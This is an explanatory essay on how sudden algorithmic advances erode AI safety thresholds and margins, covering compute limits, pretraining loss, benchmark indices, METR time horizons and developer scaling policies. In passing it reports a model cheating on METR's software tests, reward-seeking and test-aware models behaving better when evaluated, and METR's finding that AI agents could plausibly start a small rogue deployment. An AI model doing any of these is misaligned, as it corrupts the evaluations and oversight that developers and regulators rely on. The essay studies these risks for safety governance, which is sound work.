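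| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $3.3\times10^{25}$ | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| 6× | $1.7\times10^{25}$ | $2.8\times10^{24}$ | 15 months |
| 60× | $1.7\times10^{24}$ | $2.8\times10^{22}$ | 7 months |

At the sixfold annual rate, a single tenfold advance makes the threshold as outdated as 15 months of steady progress would. California's technology department recommends updates to the state's act every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). If the advance comes just after a review, the threshold will be ten times too high for most of a year, plus the time the legislature takes to act.

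Some recent frontier models have already been trained with less compute than the $10^{26}$ FLOP limit. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than this to train. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that many took far less, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of them had advanced the frontier.

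California's act still has some effect. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started a single training run above the threshold, and it must report safety incidents from then on. But the act requires a transparency report before release only for new frontier models. If Anthropic counts compute as the act does, most of its 2026 models were not frontier models under the act.

Outside estimates of how much compute these models took had also been too high. Anyone who relied on them would have overestimated how well the threshold worked and underestimated algorithmic progress. If a model reached its score with a third of the assumed compute, its algorithms were three times as efficient as outsiders had calculated.

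Algorithmic advances complicate plans to enforce a compute limit by monitoring large clusters. Suppose one chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what a data-center chip from the early 2020s manages in training. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, about 2,900 chips could achieve the same result in the same time, and many more organizations own that many. Inspectors could look for smaller clusters, but they would have more sites to watch and more ordinary computing to distinguish from forbidden training. If they don't adjust, better methods accumulate into an algorithmic overhang that anyone with an unmonitored cluster can use.

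### Can regulators adjust the threshold for efficiency?

A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which Epoch AI thought could work if pretraining algorithms were the only thing changing. Even then, the regulator would have to know how fast the algorithms improve. After two years, the rates of 3 and 60 in the table lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of 400. The lower threshold could leave the regulator supervising university research projects, while the higher one may already be too lax.

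Even if everyone agreed on the rate of efficiency gains, the number of models above the threshold would also grow quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the threshold falls sixfold while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold, so the ratio between them grows 27-fold. A rule that at first covered only the largest runs would soon cover a large part of the industry. That may be right if all those models are dangerous, but the threshold would no longer screen out many models.

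Lowering a compute threshold can correct for average algorithmic progress, but not for differences between methods in the same year. GPT-4o and o1, which was trained to reason, took nearly the same compute but had very different abilities, so no single compute threshold could have separated them. A regulator who lowered the threshold far enough to cover o1 would also have covered GPT-4o and every weaker model that took similar compute.

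Regulators could instead calculate effective compute for each model, with a multiplier for each method the developer used. They would need the training recipe, which companies guard closely, and a measured gain for each method at the relevant scale. A newly invented method has no published description or measured gain.

Some recent proposals count compute for the whole company instead of for each model. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting all the compute a company spends on making its AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little, so that companies can't escape the limit by relabeling their work. In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would require developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, according to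 Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) explains that the state could also cap that compute. The legislature has not yet acted on either measure.

A company-wide limit is harder to evade than a threshold for each model, because it would have covered both o1's reasoning training and the experiments that led to it. But a company that finds a better method will still get more capability from the compute it is allowed. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That assumption could fail during a sudden advance, since Davidson and colleagues found post-training gains that took little compute.

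### A limit on pretraining loss

Limits set in pretraining loss don't erode the way compute limits do, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss however little compute it uses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a basis for limits that all developers would share. His OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, includes the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, though developers normally keep such figures secret.

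Pachocki reports *log-perplexity*, which is the same quantity as the loss. For a text of $n$ fragments, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The middle column of the table converts each value into a typical probability $e^{-L}$, assuming natural logarithms. The test text is OpenAI's internal computer code.

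| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right fragment | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

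Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Training loss is useful for setting limits because a developer knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning or any test of dangerous abilities, and can forecast it from smaller runs. It also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. By the time of GPT-4, the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 left little room for improvement. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. A loss limit would account for each of them without anyone having to know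 how the new method worked. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, much better than compute for this reason.

But nobody can predict from the loss figures what a model will be able to do. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known these abilities would appear at these values. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower loss alone explains the mathematical results, since nearly everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

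### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. ITHome reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's AECI. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

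| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 by scaling up pretraining, without reasoning training. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on AECI. The public index ranks the four models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

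Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-4 scores 126 on the public ECI and GPT-5.2 scores 153, so someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would have seen almost none of that progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and loss has been more informative since.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable. A safety limit needs an upper bound, though, and nobody knows how much more capable a better post-training method could make the model.

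Pachocki had already listed this weakness and proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two men disagree less than the exchange suggests. They differ over how to think about abilities that post-training brings out. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates the abilities and later training draws them out. GPT-4 could already reason productively step by step, and OpenAI then developed that ability into reasoning models. If that's right, a developer could set the loss limit early enough to leave room for whatever later training might reveal. But it is hard to decide how much room to leave, because models with the same loss have had AECI scores 22 points apart, and a future method could widen the gap.

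Kaplan also worries that developers could respond to such a limit by training smaller models and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. This would be an example of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. ITHome gives Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. By that measure, a rule that favored small models could reduce safety. The evidence is weak, though, because models have become better at noticing tests, as Kaplan acknowledges, and may behave better than usual when they do.

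### Comparing losses between companies

Even for pretraining alone, developers would need a common way to measure loss. They use different test texts and divide text into fragments differently, and longer fragments are harder to predict. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for that change, and says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact.

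Microsoft made a fair comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's private test text, divided into the same fragments. The model got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Few companies will have access to a rival's private test text. Microsoft suggests reporting *bits per byte*, the loss per unit of raw text, so that losses can be compared however the text is divided. Companies would still need to agree on a test text, and a widely known text can leak into the training data.

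The choice of text can also change what the loss measures. Pachocki warns that loss on computer code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A developer who added more code to the training data could likewise lower the loss on OpenAI's test without making the model much better at anything else.

The distance to a loss limit is also hard to convert into time, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. Suppose a model is at 0.76, the limit is 0.69, and loss above the floor falls as a power of effective compute, with Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093. If the floor is 0.50, the model needs about 29 times as much effective compute to reach the limit, which would take 1.5 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the floor is 0.60, it needs about 490 times as much, which would take 2.7 years. The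 floors are invented, and the exponent comes from small models and different text, so the example shows only how much the estimate can vary with the floor.

### Test scores

The ECI measures what a finished model can do, so it reflects any improvement, whether from a better architecture, reasoning training or more time to think. Before reasoning models, the best ECI score was 130, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside the o1 preview in September, scored 136.6, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini would have taken about 13 months, and the gain to the full o1 about two years.

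Progress then stayed fast. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have been about 142, a level o1 had reached 18 months earlier. Anyone who had used the old rate to estimate when a model would cross a capability threshold needed a new estimate, because reasoning training had changed both the current level and the growth rate.

The Epoch AI analysis that dates the acceleration to April 2024 estimates its size at 90%. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration, starting in October. Epoch's method may partly explain its earlier date. Fitting two connected straight lines to data with a jump followed by steeper growth tends to place the point where they meet before the jump. The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems, because both rely heavily on tasks with answers that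 software can check, and reasoning training improves performance on those tasks most.

Nobody can calculate a model's ECI score before training it, so a limit in these units can stop a developer from releasing or using a model, but the developer can't use it to decide in advance which training run to cancel. A developer could test unfinished versions during reinforcement learning and stop when the score gets too high. Outsiders have to wait for a release, and Anthropic uses its most capable model only internally. Kaplan therefore wants independent auditors inside the companies. He would also combine a capability score with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

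A single score can also hide which ability improved. On the ECI formula's S-curve, o1's gain on MATH corresponds to a rise of 2.9 units and its gain on GPQA Diamond to a rise of 1.3. One capability number can account for both only if MATH's slope is about 2.3 times as steep as GPQA Diamond's. If the real slopes are closer together, reasoning training raised mathematical ability more than scientific knowledge, and the index averages the two. That average could overstate or understate progress relevant to biological weapons. For example, a method that improved laboratory troubleshooting but little else would barely move the index.

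Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. A model that scores 95% on MATH can gain only 5 more points, so the next large advance will hardly show there, and the index has to rely on harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

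### What each measure registers, and when

The table applies the three measures to the change from GPT-4o to o1.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | Change from GPT-4o to o1 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training starts | Probably less than 10% more | Better methods, time to think, tools |
| Pretraining loss | At the end of pretraining, with forecasts before that | Almost none | Everything after pretraining |
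| ECI | After post-training and testing | 14 points higher | Abilities outside the benchmarks |

A developer could use compute to decide which training runs need a plan, loss to decide whether to continue after pretraining, and test scores to decide on release. In May 2024, GPT-4o could have passed all of these checks even if every measurement was accurate. Seven months later, a model with the same pretraining loss scored 14 points higher. The checks would have missed this gain because they cover a model only as it was on the day of the test, and someone can later find a better way to train or run it.

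A developer can repeat the tests whenever a new method appears, and can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take back the copies, so the model's safety margin at release has to be large enough to cover post-training methods that nobody has invented yet.

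## How much of a safety margin can one advance use up?

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a safety margin of 6× in effective compute. A model counted as safely below a capability threshold only if a successor with six times its effective compute would still fall short. Anthropic also repeated its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

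### Buffers in developers' policies

The 6× buffer had to be larger than the 4× interval between tests. A model may have used 4× by the time a test comes due, which leaves 1.5×. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the whole buffer lasts about nine months and the last 1.5× about two. At that steady pace, the next test comes due before the buffer runs out, but a single new method could use up the whole buffer between tests. The step from the best earlier model to o1-mini was worth about 13 months of earlier progress on the ECI. At tenfold a year, that is roughly 12×, twice the buffer. This conversion is crude, because the ECI and effective compute need not rise together, but the 12× estimate would have to be too high by a factor of two for the buffer to have held.

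Algorithmic gains counted toward the fourfold trigger, so a large advance should have led to a test by itself. But a developer has to know the size of a gain to count it, and estimates of the gain from the transformer range from about 7-fold to about 77-fold.

Anthropic never fully established the buffer in practice. Looking back on its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to show a 6× margin, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale. That reasoning fails when an advance breaks the smooth trend, which is when a buffer matters most. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions used up part of the margin before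 anyone invented a new method. An Anthropic employee later wrote that the shortfall was significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for it not to matter.

Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024. Instead, developers would have to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold and informally estimate how further scaling and research might change the result. Anthropic explained that new research can make specific testing methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to specify how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the testing interval for post-training improvements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. The tests probably improved, but new methods could now accumulate for twice as long between them.

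The July 2026 version has no buffer or testing interval in effective compute. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These analyses suit a sudden advance better than scheduled reports do, but they depend on Anthropic recognizing the advance. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders must rely on trust. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept to the old effective-compute figure, even though that figure was probably wrong.

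Google DeepMind builds its margin into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations with an *alert threshold*, set low enough that a model should reach it before a later one reaches the dangerous level. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions replaced those numbers with regular testing, which DeepMind can make more frequent if progress speeds up. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level, and DeepMind thought a revised model might reach it within the next few months. Such an alert is useful if the next model is a revision of the last, but a new training method could take a model from below the alert threshold to above the dangerous level between two tests.

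The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The code does not set the size of the margin, so a company could choose a small or large one but would have to defend its choice. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that stop working. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been.

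### A thousandfold margin, worked through

The time horizon gives a margin that anyone can calculate. In 2025 a forum post asked how large a breakthrough would have to be to make AI dangerous within six months. The post considered only AI systems acting on their own, not people misusing them, and defined a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths. Causing one would probably take many decades of skilled human labor, its author argued, so a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, was a cautious lower bound. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 2 hours, and horizons were doubling about every six months. With $d$ for the doubling time, $H_0$ for the present horizon and $H^*$ for the dangerous one, the time left is

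$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}=0.5\times\log_2\frac{2000}{2}\approx 5\ \text{years}$$

The gap is 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings. Closing it in six months would take a doubling every 18 days or so.

The post estimated that the transformer was worth 9 to 15 months of overall AI progress, which it rounded to a year. Five such advances would then have to arrive within six months. Its author suspected that the estimate was too low, and later experiments support this. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold, which would be worth nearly two years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. But the transformer's effect was not immediate, as about two years passed between the paper that introduced it and GPT-2.

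The table keeps the post's one-year figure and shows how the margin responds to other changes.

| Change | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 years |
| A transformer-sized advance lifts the horizon from 2 to 8 hours | 8 | 4 years |
| The doubling time falls from six months to three | 10 | 2.5 years |
| The danger begins at one work-month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 3.2 years |
| All three | 4.4 | 13 months |

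No single change removes more than half of the margin, but together they remove almost four-fifths of it.

The author also considered AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which may have brought five years or more of progress in its field at once. A jump that large in programming might automate AI research, and automated researchers might then find several transformer-sized advances in quick succession. The author put the chance of automating AI research within six months below 3%. The author first put the chance of a 2,000-hour horizon in that time below 2%, then raised it to about 3% to account for unknown possibilities. The author thought a company would more likely than not see such a jump coming, because a tenfold rise has to happen before a thousandfold one.

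Commenters criticized the 2,000-hour figure. A project can take centuries of labor without containing any single task that needs a long horizon. Writing a billion words of fiction would take a person many years, but an AI system can already do it in short pieces. The relevant horizon is the length of the longest part that nobody can split up, and one commenter doubted that a catastrophe requires any such part lasting a year. The commenter suggested that a model that still often failed at one-day research tasks might be able to carry out a coordinated cyberattack on critical infrastructure around the world. If the danger begins at 8 hours, the original margin was two doublings, or one year, and a transformer-sized advance would have used up all of it.

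### How the five years have held up

No model is known to have come near 2,000 hours in the following six months, though one outcome is weak evidence about whether the 3% estimate was right. Horizons did, however, grow faster than the assumed trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours on METR's revised tests when it came out in August 2025. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 3 to 16 hours takes 2.4 doublings, or about one every three months over those seven months. Even the bottom of the interval implies a doubling time of under five months.

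*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, closing the remaining 125-fold gap would take 2.1 years from March 2026, so models would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028. The forum post's estimate, which counted from GPT-5's release, was summer 2030. About 11 months of the difference come from a higher starting level than the old trend predicted, and about 17 from assuming that the faster growth continues. However, the essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

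All of these numbers depend on a few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR (2026) revised the tests in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

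OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem much worse in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three time horizons for the model, depending on how METR scores the cheating. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours if it grew tenfold a year.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Margin left |
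|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 2.2 years |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | 1.4 years |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | less than 11 months |

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. In this case, a scoring decision changes the safety margin by more than a year, more than the forum post allowed for the transformer. The middle estimate's interval extends past the danger level.

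METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If a catastrophe requires good judgment over a long period, the time horizon on software tasks makes the safety margin look smaller than it is.

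In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies. He also finds that, at an 80% success rate, they grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in projections based on METR's chart. His argument is a good reason to doubt a date taken from the chart, but four months at one company is a short record for fitting another trend.

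The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons has proved more robust than their estimated level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or seven months on the forum post's assumptions.

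Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the easy range lies between the time horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes), so a trend fitted to that period should have overestimated later growth. Growth instead sped up, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

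Direct tests of danger give the commenters some support. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. That same spring, METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, when the forum post's method would still have shown a margin of about 125-fold. A small rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe, but an early form of the danger appeared well below 2,000 hours.

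### Gains added after a test

A margin also has to cover improvements to the tested model itself. In a 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues found that most post-training enhancements, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised it more than a 20-fold increase would have. One typical enhancement could therefore use up nearly all of Anthropic's old 6× buffer, and one of the best could equal more than three times that buffer. These gains were measured on particular benchmarks, so they may be smaller for a dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

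Reasoning training has since produced larger gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 academic fields, had risen from 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without larger training runs. They are only partial evidence of how much a model can improve after it has been tested, because the later scores came from new models, whose developers could run the tests again before release.

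GPT-5.6 Sol provides a cleaner comparison, though the gain is much smaller. Working alone, the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It scored 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several copies or helpers, which reduced its failures by about a quarter without changing the underlying model. A tester who ran only the ordinary mode would have missed that gain. OpenAI knew about the mode before release and could test it, but nobody can test a mode before release if it is invented six months later.

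### Faster research before full automation

A developer can also lose safety margin when its research speeds up, even if the models it has tested stay the same. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it, a criticism that matters more for safety margins.

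METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the criticism and says that its conclusion does not apply to the stronger Mythos Preview.

A model can fail every test of full automation and still shorten the margin. If AI help doubles the rate of progress, a six-month interval between risk reports contains what used to be a year's progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup from switching models. The pilot covered only one task, and overall progress speeds up less than one kind of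 work does if other steps hold it up.

By then METR had found that Anthropic was progressing at almost twice its earlier rate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5-fold or more. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. The February criticism had identified a real gap, which became urgent within months.

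A developer can set a safety margin on the rate of progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) treats AI that triples the pace of software progress as very dangerous, and a doubling as the warning sign at which a company should pause unless it has strong protections. Companies would measure the pace every two months, and would reach the warning sign if they made as much progress in 18 months or less as would take three years at the 2020–23 rate. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at the doubling, which Forethought treats as the warning sign.

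The long measuring period reduces false alarms from lucky streaks, but it also delays the alarm. Suppose a breakthrough triples the pace overnight. After $x$ months, the latest 18 months contain $(18-x)+3x$ months of progress at the old rate. This total reaches 36 only when $x=9$, so the alarm would sound nine months after the pace became dangerous. Forethought allows a six-month period when AI is very likely to be the cause, which would shorten the delay to three months.

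Forethought therefore adds a test of the model's abilities. If a model can't do, say, five of ten chosen research tasks by itself, the company could argue that the model won't suddenly triple the pace of research. The test works before research starts to accelerate, as long as no model that fails the tasks can still greatly speed up research.

### What builds up behind a limit

If regulators or companies try to preserve a margin by holding models below an agreed level, unused algorithmic improvements build up into an "algorithmic overhang". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that capability could return to near its original path once the limit ends, and that other developers could steal the unused methods or learn of them through leaks.

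The size of the overhang depends on how much progress continues behind the limit. Let $g$ be the normal growth rate of the logarithm of effective compute, $a$ the part that comes from algorithms, and $P$ the length of the limit in years. If physical compute stands still during the limit and algorithms improve as usual, the limit delays the threshold by

$$\text{delay}=P\left(1-\frac{a}{g}\right)$$

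as long as the overhang is smaller than the margin. Suppose the margin is 10× and effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, so that models would cross the threshold in one year without a limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a one-year limit creates a threefold overhang. When the limit ends, 3.3× remains, which takes another six months. The year-long limit has delayed the crossing by six months. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the delay is under three months.

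In the threefold case, a three-year limit would produce a 27-fold overhang, larger than the 10× margin. Developers could then cross the threshold with their first large training run after the limit. They would cross it two years later than without a limit, but in one jump, and tests on the models in use would have shown a full 10× margin until the limit ended.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on pretraining loss would be worth having. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the added time. People could use that time to improve safeguards and security, and regulators could lift the limit gradually or keep it. Nearly every other way to slow AI also creates some potential for faster progress later. Companies that move computers from capability research to safety work can move them back, and companies that delay releases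 accumulate stronger models internally.

A loss limit would leave a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep using better post-training methods. But those methods would keep reducing the safety margin. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that fewer unused methods accumulate.

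## What happened to safety margins in cryptography when new algorithms appeared?

Cryptographers have stated safety margins as numbers since the 1970s, long before Anthropic tried a 6× buffer. They publish their methods and invite others to attack them, so there is a record of how the margins held up. Most shrank slowly, but a few shrank sharply after a single paper, and at least one disappeared.

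### Security in bits

A method has a *security level* of $k$ bits if the best known attack takes about $2^k$ basic operations. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. At 128 bits, a common target, a billion machines that each perform a billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years. Written out, the level is

$$k=\min_{A\,\in\,\text{known attacks}}\log_2\big(\text{cost of }A\big)$$

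A security level accounts only for attacks that somebody has found. Nobody has proved that the public-key methods in wide use are hard to break, and a proof would settle P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. A new attack can therefore lower a security level at any time. Tests of AI models have the same weakness because they also cover only known methods.

A margin in bits converts to time in the same way as a margin in effective compute. Suppose attackers can perform $2^{80}$ operations today and that this number doubles every two years. A 128-bit method then has a margin of 48 doublings, or 96 years. Discovering an attack that removes 20 bits immediately shortens that margin by 40 years.

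Key length is also counted in bits, but it is different from security level. *RSA*, a public-key method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Cryptographers rate a 2,048-bit RSA key at a security level of only 112 bits, because attackers have much faster methods than trying every key.

### Slow erosion

In 1977, RSA's inventors published a 129-digit number, RSA-129, as a challenge. One of them, Ronald Rivest, made the best-known failed prediction in cryptography when he estimated that breaking such a key would take about 40 quadrillion years. Martin Gardner reported the estimate in his *Scientific American* column. In April 1994, Derek Atkins, Arjen Lenstra and others factored the number after about eight months of work, with help from some 600 volunteers.

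Much of that failure came from a bad estimate. The inventors' 1978 paper gives a formula for the number of operations the fastest method they knew would need to factor a number $n$, $e^{\sqrt{\ln n\,\ln\ln n}}$. For RSA-129 this comes to about $6\times10^{17}$ operations, or 19,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million a second. The 1994 team used about 5,000 years of work by a machine that performs a million instructions a second, or $1.6\times10^{17}$ instructions. The close match is partly luck, because operations and instructions are not quite equivalent and the team used a newer method. But anyone who had used the formula and allowed for more and faster computers would have made a far better estimate than 40 quadrillion years.

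Cryptographers have since used factoring records to check such estimates. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports the record factoring of an 829-bit number, which took 2,700 years of processor time. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, said that regular records are needed to update key size recommendations.

That record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with help from AI coding agents, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number using Claude. Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the agents helped move existing software to graphics processors, which made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper. The whole computation cost roughly $414,000.

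The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

This formula leaves out a factor that changes slowly with size, but it shows how far the records are from the keys in common use.

| Key length | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion |

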